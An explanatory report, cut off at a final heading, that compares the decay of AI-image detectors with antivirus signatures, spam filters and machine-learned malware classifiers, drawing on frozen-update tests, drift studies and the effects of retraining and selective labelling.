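# Do AI-image detectors go out of date like antivirus signatures and spam filters, and how often should they be retrained?

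## What a detector recognises and how its decline is measured

An AI-image detector is a program that judges whether a picture came from a generator, an AI model such as Midjourney or Stable Diffusion that produces images. Investigators use detectors in media forensics, and online platforms use them in content moderation. A detector learns from the pictures that exist when its makers train it, but companies keep releasing new generators. If nobody updates the detector, its accuracy on new pictures may fall, a decline called decay.

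Antivirus programs and spam filters have the same difficulty. They lost accuracy as malware (malicious files) and spam changed, so their makers updated them more often. Whether image detectors decline in the same way, and how often their makers should retrain them, depends partly on what each kind of program recognises.

### Signatures, weighted rules and trained classifiers

A signature is a fixed pattern, usually written by an analyst, that identifies a known malicious file or family of files. In ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, the pattern is a fragment of the malware's bytes in hexadecimal, with wildcards for bytes that may vary (*Body-based Signature Content Format*). One example in the manual begins `64[4-4]61616161`, which matches the byte 64, then any four bytes, then the byte 61 four times. ClamAV's *Extended signature format* adds fields for the malware's name, the file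 type and where in the file the scanner should look. Stevens (2017), a security researcher, analysed a ClamAV signature for Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords. For that signature, the scanner checks only Windows program files and searches their second section for one sequence of bytes.

A simpler kind of signature is a checksum of the whole file, a short number that changes if any byte changes. For that reason, an older ClamAV manual limits this method to static malware. A byte pattern still matches when other parts of the file change, but it fails if someone alters the fragment itself beyond what the wildcards allow.

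Spam filters often weigh several weak signs together. SpamAssassin, a free mail filter, has hundreds of rules, each with a score, that test for single features of a message. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the filter adds up the scores of the rules that match and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold. In the simplest configuration of the score file, the rule DEAR_WINNER scores 3.099 points and GUARANTEED_100_PERCENT scores 2.699. Neither reaches the default threshold of 5.0 alone, but a message that matches both gets 5.798 and counts as spam, unless it also matches a rule with a negative score. People write the rules, but a perceptron, a small learning program, set most of the scores, with a target of about one false alarm in 2,500 legitimate messages. SpamAssassin's documentation calls the 5.0 threshold "quite aggressive" and suggests 8.0 or 10.0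 for internet providers, which would wrongly flag less mail but let more spam through.

A trained classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into two classes. Drebin, a classifier of Android apps that Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, rebuilt for their experiments, is a fairly simple one. It describes each app by a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission. During training, an algorithm receives apps with the labels "malware" and "legitimate" and gives every feature a weight. The score of a new app is then

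f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if the app has feature i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature. This is the same sum as in SpamAssassin, except that the examples decide which features matter. With only two features one could draw the boundary between the classes as a straight line on paper. The line's position depends on the training examples: as Kan and colleagues show, a larger share of malware among them pushes it towards the legitimate apps, so that the classifier catches more malware and raises more false alarms.

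Image detectors are trained classifiers too. Most use neural networks, which derive their own features from the pixels, so it is harder to know what they have learned.

### What an image detector picks up

Most generators belong to one of three types:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns through a contest between two networks, one of which makes images while the other tries to tell them from real ones.
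- A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which a further network, the decoder of an "autoencoder", expands into pixels.
- An autoregressive model produces a picture as a sequence of small units, in the way a language model produces text, as Damm, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *PRADA*, describe. OpenAI says that GPT-4o's image generator is of this type, according to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*.

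All three types can leave statistical traces that people do not see. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, took 1,000 images from each generator, filtered out the visible scene and averaged the remaining noise. Averaging largely cancels random noise and leaves any regular pattern. When a diffusion model's decoder enlarged the compressed picture by a factor of 4, the pattern had peaks at frequencies that were multiples of 1/4, and with a factor of 8 the peaks were at multiples of 1/8. The trace thus comes from the generator's design, so a generator with a different design can leave a different trace.

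Some detectors depend on that trace almost as narrowly as an antivirus signature depends on specific bytes. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) studied a method that passes a picture through an autoencoder and checks how much it changes, since a picture that has already been through the same autoencoder changes very little. The method caught 94–100% of images from several Stable Diffusion versions when it used their exact decoder, while wrongly flagging 5% of real photographs, but it caught only 7–42% when it used near-identical versions of the decoder.

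Most detectors seem to be less brittle than this. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues erased the frequency peaks from generated images and ran the detectors again (*Beyond Spectral Peaks*, 2025). Of the five neural detectors that had worked well on the untouched images, one caught about half as many as before, and the other four lost at most about a quarter on average. These detectors might therefore still catch images from a new generator whose peaks lie elsewhere. Mandelli and colleagues say it is still hard to explain what the detectors use instead of the peaks.

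In another approach, researchers leave a large general-purpose vision model unchanged and train only a linear classifier on its image-level features, the numbers it uses to summarise each picture. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that such detectors work well on generators they were not trained on, and often beat detectors trained from scratch for the task. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) casts doubt on whether they judge the content of the picture. In its tests on photographs with only one AI-made region, general-purpose detectors responded to traces of the autoencoder across the whole image and failed to find the region.

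The remaining cue is implausible content, which people can also see. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) sorts it into five kinds: anatomical errors, stylistic oddities, objects that could not work, violations of physics, and historically or socially unlikely scenes. *Align, Don't Blend* (2025) points out that a detector that looks only for such mistakes misses a generated image that has none, even if its pixels carry a clear trace. Corvi and colleagues noted in 2023 that generators were making fewer visible errors, so this cue weakens as generators improve.

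### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUC

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious, spam or AI-made items that a detector flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags. Both rates depend on the detector's threshold, and the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. Fawcett argues in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that a missed spam message is a slight irritation, while a false alarm can make an important message disappear.

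AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It equals the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, so it does not depend on the choice of a single threshold.

A detector can keep a high AUC while its detection rate falls sharply. In the following example, which uses invented scores, a detector scores each picture from 0 to 1 and flags those that score 0.50 or higher. Its makers trained it on pictures from an old generator, before two new generators, A and B, appeared.

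| Pictures | Scores | AUC against the photographs | Flagged at 0.50 | Flagged at 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Old generator | 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| New generator A | 0.28, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.96 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| New generator B | 0.04, 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.60 | 0.56 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

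Pairing each of A's five pictures with each of the five photographs gives 25 pairs. The generated picture has the higher score in 24 of them, so the AUC for A is 24/25, or 0.96. For B this happens in only 14 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.56. The detection rate at the old threshold is 20% for both generators, so the two cases can't be distinguished by that rate alone. For A, a lower threshold raises the detection rate to 80% with no false alarms. To catch four of B's five pictures, the threshold would have to drop to about 0.11, where the detector also flags three of the five photographs, so B calls for retraining instead.

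Both situations occur in practice. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, tested detectors on images from 42 generators. On one variant of the generator FLUX.1, the detector DMID had an AUC of about 0.92 but caught only 35% of the images at its default threshold of 0.5. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, adjusted the thresholds of nine existing detectors using 100 sample images, without retraining. The accuracy of RINE, which was trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, rose from 69.4% to 96.3% on a test with Midjourney images. But CNNSpot, an older detector with the same training data, stayed at about 49–50% on images from BigGAN, no better than chance.

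Yang and colleagues' method assumes that a new generator shifts the scores of all its images by about the same amount. A platform that receives images from many generators may find that no single threshold suits them all. It also has to choose the threshold in advance, which researchers do not always do. For example, the accuracy figures in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) use whichever threshold best separates real from generated images in the test set, and the paper gives accuracy less weight than AUC partly for this reason.

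### Why accuracy falls

Researchers use the term "concept drift" for any change over time in the items a classifier receives or in what separates the classes. The cause of the drift affects how fast the change happens and whether new training examples will help for long.

One cause of a detector's decline is adversarial adaptation, in which people change what they produce to escape detection. Updating a spam filter, for example, gives spammers a reason to change their messages again. Fawcett describes how, once filters searched for the word "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or put invisible HTML comments in the middle of words. When filters began to count words statistically, spammers padded their messages with ordinary English.

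Material also changes for reasons unrelated to the detector. In April 2003, sellers used spam to advertise playing cards with pictures of "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon ended, and Fawcett notes that few of the words peculiar to it were useful to a filter afterwards. Similarly, a company that gives its image generator a new decoder to get sharper pictures may unintentionally alter the statistical trace. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the trace "shifts with every release".

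Finally, a picture can lose its trace after it is generated. Social networks compress and resize most uploaded pictures, which blurs or overwrites the fine patterns. One detector in Pandey's study lost 19 to 27 percentage points after a single resize followed by saving as JPEG, and also after a mild blur. Gushchin and colleagues found that the AUC of the detector SPAI fell from 0.74 on clean pictures to 0.54 on processed copies of them.

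The generators in that comparison were the same before and after, so the detector's age did not cause the loss. The loss would be present on the detector's first day of use, and it becomes concept drift only if the processing changes, for instance because a platform starts to compress images more heavily. Training on more varied material may help. On the hardest processed pictures in *REALIS*, the best ready-made detector had an AUC of 0.550, and the best one that Gushchin and colleagues trained on their own data reached 0.752. But that data included images from newer generators as well as processed pictures, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to either.

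### Tests in date order

A frozen test measures decay directly, because researchers stop updating the detector on a set date and then run it on material that appeared later. For instance, Kan and colleagues trained malware classifiers on apps from 2014 and ran them unchanged on apps from 2015 to 2018.

Many published accuracy figures come from a random split, in which researchers shuffle all their material, train on one part and test on the rest. Suppose they have 10,000 pictures from each of ten generators, released between 2022 and 2026, and hold back a random tenth for the test. The training set then contains about 9,000 pictures from every generator, including the newest, so the test includes no unfamiliar generators. In service, the detector would have to classify pictures from the 2026 generators without having been trained on any of them. A split by date reproduces that situation,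 for example by training on everything up to the end of 2024 and testing on everything later. The difference can be large. For Drebin, the F1 score (a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct) was 0.85 with random splits and 0.47 in date order.

To keep a test fair, Kan and colleagues also require that the malicious and legitimate items come from the same period, because a classifier may otherwise learn to tell old files from new ones. Image tests have a similar weakness, since real and generated pictures often differ in size or file format. Pandey found that image width alone was enough to tell the AI pictures from the photographs in Chameleon, a widely used collection of realistic examples of both. On another collection, Pandey's own detector scored either 4.4 points above its rival or 9.7 points below it, depending on how the photographs were matched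 to the size of the generated images. A drop of a few points from one year's test to the next can therefore come from the choice of photographs, even if the detector recognises AI images as well as before.

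## Antivirus signatures and the move from quarterly to hourly updates

Between 1991 and 2004, the usual advice on updating antivirus software went from once a quarter to once an hour. *The Updating Game* (Rosenberger, 2004) dates the quarterly advice to 1991, monthly to 1996, weekly to 1998 and daily to 1999. By mid-2000 experts wanted several updates a day. They then settled for several a week, but in 2004 they began to ask for hourly updates.

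The column, in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin, satirizes this trend. Rosenberger compares updates to an addiction to painkillers, and calculates that a firm with 10,000 PCs would need more than 87 million connection attempts a year. He gives no sources for the earlier dates. For 2004 he quotes a press release in which Graham Cluley of Sophos, an antivirus company, said that daily updates no longer worked and that software should check for new ones every hour.

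Other accounts confirm the trend, though not every date. According to Millard's *Bridging the gap between Red-alert virus situation and quality file-signature release* (2002), vendors before 1995 posted floppy disks to their customers every quarter, or every month to those who paid more. This was frequent enough because viruses also travelled on disks, so they spread slowly. One called Form took six years to become the most common virus of its time. The Concept virus, which infected documents instead of programs, appeared in August 1995. Many virus writers copied it, infected documents spread by email, and vendors moved to weekly updates over the internet. Daily updates were being discussed earlier than Rosenberger's date suggests. In a 1997 Virus Bulletin editorial, technical editor Jakub Kaminski wrote that access to them was "becoming a necessity" for vendors who wanted to stay in business.

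Some vendors issued updates much less often than every hour. An undated IBM brochure for Norton AntiVirus offers automatic updates "up to once a week", when 10 to 15 new viruses appeared every day. Seltzer (2005), in *Why Is Symantec So Slow with Updates?*, found that Symantec, which made Norton, still kept most customers on a weekly schedule unless there was a serious outbreak. McAfee was about to start daily updates, except at weekends, and Sophos seemed to release several a day. The hourly figure from 2004 was therefore advice on how often to check for updates, and few companies issued them that often.

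### How long a new signature took

An update helps against a new virus only once the vendor has written a signature for it. In early 2004 AV-Test, a German testing group, measured how long this took. Its scripts checked the vendors' servers every five minutes for new signature files. For each of four new viruses (Dumaru.Y, MyDoom.A, Bagle.A and Bagle.B), AV-Test counted the hours from the first sighting anywhere in the world to the first public update that detected it.

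Datamation published the averages for 23 programs. Kaspersky was fastest at 6 hours 51 minutes, Symantec took 27 hours 10 minutes, and the slowest program took almost 30 hours. The median was 12 hours 17 minutes. A program that caught a virus without an update got a time of zero for it, so the averages partly reflect how well each program recognised unfamiliar malware. Four viruses are also a small sample. Some customers waited longer than these figures suggest. AV-Test's manager, Marx, points out in *Antivirus outbreak response testing and impact* that a first update sometimes detected a virus only incompletely, or did not reach all of a vendor's download servers at once.

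These times make it possible to estimate what each shorter interval gained. If a vendor needs L hours to publish a signature, and a customer's software checks for updates every T hours, the customer is unprotected for L + T/2 hours on average, since the signature appears at a random moment between two checks. With L at 12 hours, the result is:

- 96 hours with weekly checks
- 24 hours with daily checks
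- 12.5 hours with hourly checks

Going from weekly to daily checks saves 72 hours, and going from daily to hourly saves another 11.5. Checking more than hourly gains the customer almost nothing, because nearly all of the remaining delay is the vendor's. Rosenberger joked that even customers who received updates continuously would lag behind the newest viruses, because vendors spend hours preparing each update.

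Shkesters (2005), in *test this*, relayed results from a later AV-Test round covering the 16 largest Windows worm outbreaks of 2005. Most major antivirus products responded faster than before but still had trouble keeping up with the amount of new malware.

Some outbreaks spread too fast for any update schedule. Millard reports that malware of the early 2000s infected more than a quarter of a million PCs within nine hours, less than the median response time AV-Test measured in 2004. After the LoveLetter virus appeared, imitators released so many variants that vendors needed seven updates in 24 hours.

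### Virus Bulletin's test with frozen updates

Response times show how quickly vendors reacted, but not how much protection customers lost without updates. Virus Bulletin began measuring this in 2009 with its RAP ("Reactive and Proactive") test. In *VB RAP testing*, Hawes (2009) describes the first version, which compared detection rates for malware from the three weeks before a deadline with those for malware from the week after it. He expected detection to drop sharply in that last week, above all for products whose makers relied on fast reactions.

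A later version, which Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* sets out, uses periods of ten days:

1. The testers let the product update itself over the internet, then give it malware that they and their partners captured during the previous ten days.
2. They cut the internet connection. The product now gets no updates and cannot consult its maker's online ("cloud") service.
3. They collect new malware for ten days.
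4. They give this new malware to the frozen product.

The test uses only Windows program files, roughly 2,200 to 3,300 for each day. The testers never run them. They copy each file to the test computer over a network and count a detection if the product blocks the copy. A small tool then opens and reads the files that got through, which gives the product a second chance to block them.

Virus Bulletin splits each ten-day period in half and calculates a detection rate for each half. The average of the first two rates is the reactive score R, and the average of the last two is the proactive score P. The overall score is (2R + P)/3, which gives detection before the freeze twice as much weight as detection after it. In June 2017, Adaware had an R of 93.51% and a P of 62.39%, for an overall score of 83.14%. Most of the decline is visible only in the four separate rates.

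Virus Bulletin's table for that month lists 33 products, 30 of them with usable results. The rates below come from one of the two Windows versions in the test.

| When the malware appeared | Adaware | Median of 30 products | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 days before the freeze | 94.5% | 93.8% | 36.1% | 97.9% |
| 1 to 5 days before the freeze | 92.5% | 91.3% | 46.7% | 97.0% |
| 1 to 5 days after the freeze | 73.2% | 72.8% | 19.6% | 82.5% |
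| 6 to 10 days after the freeze | 51.5% | 51.7% | 16.5% | 67.2% |

Adaware was close to the median in every period, so it is a fair example. Its detection rate fell by 19 points between the last days before the freeze and the first days after it. The product lost its updates and its cloud service at the same time, so the missing cloud service may explain part of this drop. Its detection rate fell by another 22 points between the two periods after the freeze, as its signatures became about five days older. This second drop is easier to interpret because the product had no updates or cloud service in either period.

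The small difference between the first two rows is consistent with this. Even with full internet access, most products caught slightly fewer of the newest files, presumably because their makers had not yet dealt with all of them.

The lowest figures are less reliable. The 19.6% came from a product called Clearsight, which detected 44.5% of the malware from the same days on the other Windows version, and that gap points to a technical fault. AVG appeared to improve slightly between the two periods after the freeze, from 60.7% to 62.8%, but on the other version it fell from 76.6% to 65.7%. Hawes had warned readers in 2009 not to rely heavily on a single round, since even national holidays could affect the results. But all 30 products detected less in the first five days after the freeze than in the five days before it, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

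Many of the companies behind the 30 products license their scanning engine from a competitor, so the 30 scores are not independent. In the last period, nine products, including Bitdefender's, scored between 51.4% and 51.9%, so the median largely reflects one engine. Two others, K7 and Defenx, both scored 30.37%.

Three other products, from ESET, Kaspersky and Tencent, score zero in every column, including those for malware from before the freeze. These zeros cannot be real detection rates, because the same products found every file in the certification part of the test. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures* let vendors withdraw from tests with frozen updates, so these three probably did not take part. Two of them had done well in a similar test three years earlier.

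### Detecting malware without a specific signature

That earlier test, AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014*, gave much better results. AV-Comparatives, an independent testing organisation, froze 13 products on 7 March 2014, switched off their cloud services, and tested them on 1,200 widespread malware samples, one per variant, that first appeared shortly after that date. Protection rates ranged from 57% for AhnLab to 98% for Bitdefender, with Kaspersky at 97% and ESET at 90%.

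None of the products had a signature written for these particular files. They relied on methods that need no exact match:

- **Generic signatures** describe code that many members of a malware family share, so they can also match members that appear later.
- **Heuristic rules** look for suspicious features in a file, much as SpamAssassin's rules do in a message.
- **Behaviour blockers** watch a program while it runs and stop it when it tries to make changes that are typical of malware.

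All of these slow the decay because they depend on things that are harder to change than a string of bytes. Wolfgang Kandek of the security company Qualys told SC Magazine that criminals frequently use automated tools to alter the structure of their malware. Such a tool can produce a new file that no existing byte pattern matches. But ransomware still has to encrypt its victims' documents, and a behaviour blocker may detect that.

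AV-Comparatives ran every file that a product had failed to recognise, to see whether the behaviour blocker would stop it. Virus Bulletin ran no files, so behaviour blockers had nothing to react to. This difference may explain much of the gap between Bitdefender's 98% in 2014 and the 51.5% that its business product scored in the last days of the 2017 test, but it is unlikely to be the only reason. AV-Comparatives chose widespread malware, which vendors have more reason to prepare for, and the two tests took place three years apart with different products. Vendors could also choose whether to enter the 2014 test, so those with weak detection of new malware may have stayed out.

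Some of the 2014 scores are generous as well, because AV-Comparatives counted it as half a success when a product asked the user whether to allow a file. eScan blocked 851 of the 1,200 samples by itself and asked about another 348, which gave it a score of 85%. Without the half credit, it would have scored 71%. Bitdefender's score didn't depend on half credit. It also raised only three false alarms on AV-Comparatives' collection of clean files, so it didn't achieve its score by flagging everything that looked unusual.

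A drawback of behaviour blockers is that the malware is already running when they act. In several cases they warned about some of a sample's changes but missed others, which AV-Comparatives counted as failures. It recommended behaviour blockers only as a complement to scanning.

By 2017 some vendors had added trained classifiers to these methods. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) lists small machine-learning models on the user's computer, alongside heuristics and behavioural analysis. When these could not classify a file, the program sent a description of it to larger models in the cloud, which could return a result within milliseconds. Such models can recognise files that no analyst has seen, but they also become less accurate over time.

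A cloud service makes updates faster because the vendor can change a rule on its own servers for every connected customer at once. It also hides part of the detection method from malware authors, who can otherwise test a new file against the latest signatures before releasing it. But AV-Comparatives was sceptical in 2014, observing that most cloud services still worked mainly from lists of known malware, and that some cloud-dependent products missed several of its samples weeks later, even with the connection restored.

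### Infection rates with expired antivirus software

Frozen tests measure how many files a product detects, not how many computers become infected. Microsoft's Security Intelligence Report gave infection rates for a period that included the first half of 2014. They cover Windows 8 and 8.1 computers outside company networks (mostly home PCs). According to SC Magazine, the rate was 0.6% on computers with up-to-date security software, 2.2% on those with expired software and 2.4% on those with none.

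The rate was thus 75% lower with current software than with no protection, but only 8% lower with expired software. Microsoft's *Your Antivirus protection has expired. So what?* concludes that expired software is generally only slightly better than none. It explains that people ended up with expired software because many new PCs came with a trial version that stopped receiving updates after 30, 60 or 90 days unless the owner paid. Expired software was running on 9.3% of the computers.

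These numbers fit the steep decline in the RAP test, but they do not prove that the missing updates caused the infections, because Microsoft compared people who had made different choices. Someone who ignores months of reminders about an expired trial may also put off Windows updates or open more risky attachments, and would then get more infections even with current antivirus software. Switching off updates on randomly chosen computers would be a fairer test, but nobody could do that to real customers.

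The figures also group trials that had expired a week earlier with trials that had expired a year earlier, so the 2.2% does not show how quickly protection declined. Microsoft had an interest in the result because it supplied its own free antivirus program with Windows 8, and that program did not start automatically on PCs that came with another company's trial.

### Updates and test results in 2026

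The hourly schedule that Rosenberger mocked is now the default in ESET Endpoint Antivirus, a business product, according to ESET's online help. The program also reports its detection engine as out of date after seven days by default, according to ESET's *Update* page. The same page describes a delayed update channel and a way to return to the previous version, since a faulty update can also do harm.

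Microsoft issues new signatures for its Defender program every three to four hours, but Windows Update installs them only once a day, according to Winhelponline's *How to Change Microsoft Defender Definitions Update Frequency*. Microsoft was still publishing these packages in November 2026 and says it works on them continually. It no longer depends on them for the most urgent cases. According to Microsoft's documentation, the cloud service, which is on by default, can deliver a fix within minutes, before the next regular update.

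AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) shows how these methods complement each other. In March, it tested 20 consumer products on 10,000 malware samples. The products recognised an average of 91.2% of the files offline and 96.8% online. AV-Comparatives then ran the files each product had missed, which let the behaviour blockers act and raised average protection to 99.79%. Panda, which depended most on online detection and behaviour blocking, went from 56.1% offline to 88.2% online and 99.17% in the final step. It also raised the most false alarms, 54, compared with an average of 14 and two for Kaspersky.

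The offline figure of 91.2% does not mean that decay has slowed since 2017. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples in early February and installed the latest updates before it began testing in March, so vendors had about a month to write signatures for even the newest files. In the RAP test, products with current updates did about as well on malware only a few days old. Shared engines are still common, and ten of the 20 products run on engines from Bitdefender, Avira or Avast.

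AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) used newer malware, exposing the products to about 200 live malicious web addresses with updates and cloud services on. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covers the longer round, in which seven of 20 products earned the highest award. Both tests allowed updates, so the 2014 and 2017 tests, which withheld them, remain the better guide to how quickly an antivirus program declines without updates.

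## Malware classifiers trained by machine learning

Trained classifiers can recognise malware that no analyst has examined, so they should last longer than signatures without an update, and they seem to. They still become less accurate, usually over weeks or months, but studies disagree about how fast.

### Why undated tests inflate accuracy

Malware comes in families, groups of programs that share much of their code. A random split puts some members of nearly every family into the training data, which makes it easy for the classifier to recognise the other members in the test data. According to Kan and colleagues, this is why the Android classifier Drebin scored much higher with random splits than with splits by date, where the test data also included new families.

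The share of malware in the test also affects a classifier's score. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate apps. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malware, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so 64% of its flags are correct and its F1 score is 0.71. If 900 of the 1,000 apps are malware, the same classifier raises 720 correct alarms and only 5 false ones, and its F1 score rises to 0.89.

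Estimates of the share of malware among real Android apps range from about 6% to 16%, and Kan and colleagues used 10% in their tests. Some earlier tests used far more. MaMaDroid, another Android classifier, had a published F1 score of up to 0.99 in a test where 86% of the apps were malware. When the 2019 version of *TESSERACT* tested it in date order with 10% malware, the score was 0.32.

### Area under time

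A single score for a test lasting several years does not show when the classifier declined. Kan and colleagues therefore calculate the score separately for each month and summarise the monthly results as the area under time (AUT):

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ₊₁) + f(xₖ)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f is the score, such as F1, f(xₖ) is its value in month k, and N is the number of months. The formula gives the area under straight lines joining the monthly scores, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1. It is close to a plain average, except that the first and last months count half as much as the others.

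With monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, for example, the AUT is (0.8 + 0.6)/2, or 0.7. The same scores in reverse order would also give 0.7, so the AUT over a long period measures average performance and can hide a decline. Kan and colleagues therefore also calculate it for shorter periods. The table gives some of their results for Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. Both were trained on apps from 2014 and not updated afterwards.

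| Months after the end of training | Drebin (AUT of F1) | DeepDrebin (AUT of F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 7–9 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 13–15 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 22–24 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 25–27 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 43–45 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 46–48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Drebin's score hardly declined for nine months, then fell by about a third within half a year. The neural network did better in the second year, but over all four years the two scored almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.49. Both had partly recovered by late 2018, before their scores fell sharply in the last quarter, so a classifier's score depends on both its age and which malware is in circulation.

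Over the four years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms. Kan and colleagues tried to reduce the misses by raising the share of malware in the training data to 55%. Drebin then missed 10,409 malicious apps but raised 12,053 false alarms, and its AUT improved by only 0.01, so the change did little to offset the decay.

### What retraining, selective labelling and rejection bought

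Kan and colleagues then compared several ways to slow the decline. The most thorough was to label every new app and retrain once a month. Selective labelling, which researchers call active learning, took less work because an analyst labelled only the apps that the classifier was least certain about. A third option, rejection, left the classifier unchanged but set doubtful apps aside for a person to examine.

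| Method | Apps to label over 48 months | Drebin (AUT of F1) | DeepDrebin (AUT of F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| Label 1% of new apps | 1,993 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| Label 10% | 20,127 | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| Label 25% | 50,355 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Label all | 201,490 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Rejection | 0 | 0.537 | 0.613 |

Labelling 1% of the apps produced nearly half the improvement of labelling them all. This matters because labelling takes a lot of work. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 files a day by hand. Labelling every app in this experiment would have meant labelling about 138 a day for four years, while labelling a quarter of them would have meant about 34 a day.

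With Drebin, rejection set aside 29,391 apps, almost 15 times as many as an analyst would have to label under the 1% option, and gained less than a third as much. In the 2019 version, which covered two years, rejection even lowered MaMaDroid's score, from 0.317 to 0.280.

Even with monthly retraining on every app, Drebin scored below the 0.85 it had reached with random splits, presumably because each month brings some malware that resembles nothing before it. In practice the result would probably be worse, because a company that retrains every month has to use newer and less reliable labels than the experiment did. The experiment's labels were based on the verdicts of many antivirus programs, and those verdicts take about a year to stabilize, according to research cited in the 2019 version.

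Selective labelling also works on Windows malware. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the first month of EMBER, a public collection of data on Windows program files from 2017 and 2018. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the classifier detected 56.6% of later malware on average without retraining, and 86.7% when it was retrained monthly with labels for every file. With labels for only the tenth of new files it was least certain about, it detected 85.5%, compared with 79.0% with labels for a random tenth.

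Minnei and colleagues also tried retraining the classifier without analysts. They let it label new files and added the ones it was most confident about to its training data. The detection rate fell to between 47% and 52%, below that of the classifier they had not retrained. Some of the automatic labels were wrong, and retraining on them reinforced the errors.

Kan and colleagues got a better result from an unchanged classifier on EMBER, with an AUT of 0.80 for the F1 score over 21 months. They concluded that Windows malware drifts much less than Android malware. But they trained on three months of files instead of one, used a different learning algorithm and did not fix the false alarm rate at 1%. On Android, Minnei and colleagues started with several years of training data, and retraining improved a linear classifier only from 74.9% to 82.2%. The time span of the training data may therefore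 matter as much as the operating system.

EMBER is also an imperfect record of natural drift. Its makers deliberately put harder-to-detect malware into the 2018 files, and the F1 score in Kan and colleagues' test dropped after January 2018. Kan and colleagues found almost no decline for malicious PDF files (an AUT of 0.97), but that test lasted only ten weeks.

### Sophos's 16 monthly models

Harang and Ducau (2018), in *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*, studied drift on a much larger scale at Sophos. For each month from January 2017 to April 2018, they collected 3 million Windows program files that first appeared that month. About 30% were malicious. They trained 16 neural networks, one on each month's files, and ran each network on files from later months.

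Harang and Ducau measured their network's confidence instead of its accuracy. An ordinary neural network assigns every file to one of its classes, often with a high score, even if the file is unlike anything in the training data. Harang and Ducau's design gives each class several outputs. These compete during training, and as a result they agree only on files close to the training examples. The network multiplies the outputs for each class and adds up the results to get a confidence score from 0 to 1. The score is low for files that are unfamiliar or near the boundary between malware and legitimate software.

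The share of files with low confidence (0.1 or less) rose by about 1 percentage point a quarter, while the share with high confidence (0.9 or more) fell by about 4. Harang and Ducau interpret the rise as the rate at which new malware appears and the fall as the rate at which familiar families disappear. They conclude that most drift comes from the loss of familiar malware and that malware authors innovate slowly.

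The percentages can be interpreted in other ways. They cover all files, about 70% of which were legitimate, so changes in ordinary software probably contributed to both trends. And if the share of files classified with high confidence fell by 4 points while the low-confidence share rose by 1, the medium-confidence share must have risen by 3. Some of the additional medium-confidence files could be altered versions of familiar malware.

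However, Harang and Ducau have separate evidence that malware was not altered much. For nine common malware families, they measured how much each month's files differed from the most similar file in the same family from January 2017. Only one family, the worm Ramnit-A, may have become less similar over time. They suggest that few malware authors were trying to evade machine learning in particular. Sophos had an interest in this conclusion because it sells antivirus software that uses machine learning. The data also end in early 2018.

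A classifier can also recognise some malware from new families. WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread around the world in May 2017, was not in the January training data. The January network made high-confidence classifications of 55.9% of the study's 20,372 WannaCry files and detected more than 99.9% of those. Harang and Ducau think WannaCry shared features with earlier ransomware.

The same network did much worse on HWorld, another family missing from its training data. It had high confidence on only 2.75% of 138,429 files and detected 94.3% of those. Harang and Ducau do not give detection rates for the remaining files of either family. The January network must have caught more than half of the WannaCry files, but it is unclear how much of HWorld it missed.

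Retraining quickly improved detection of both families. A network from late summer 2017, with 1,365 WannaCry files in its training data, detected 97.65% of all WannaCry files with high confidence. For HWorld, 12,583 training examples were enough to reach 99.96%.

### A faster decline at Avast

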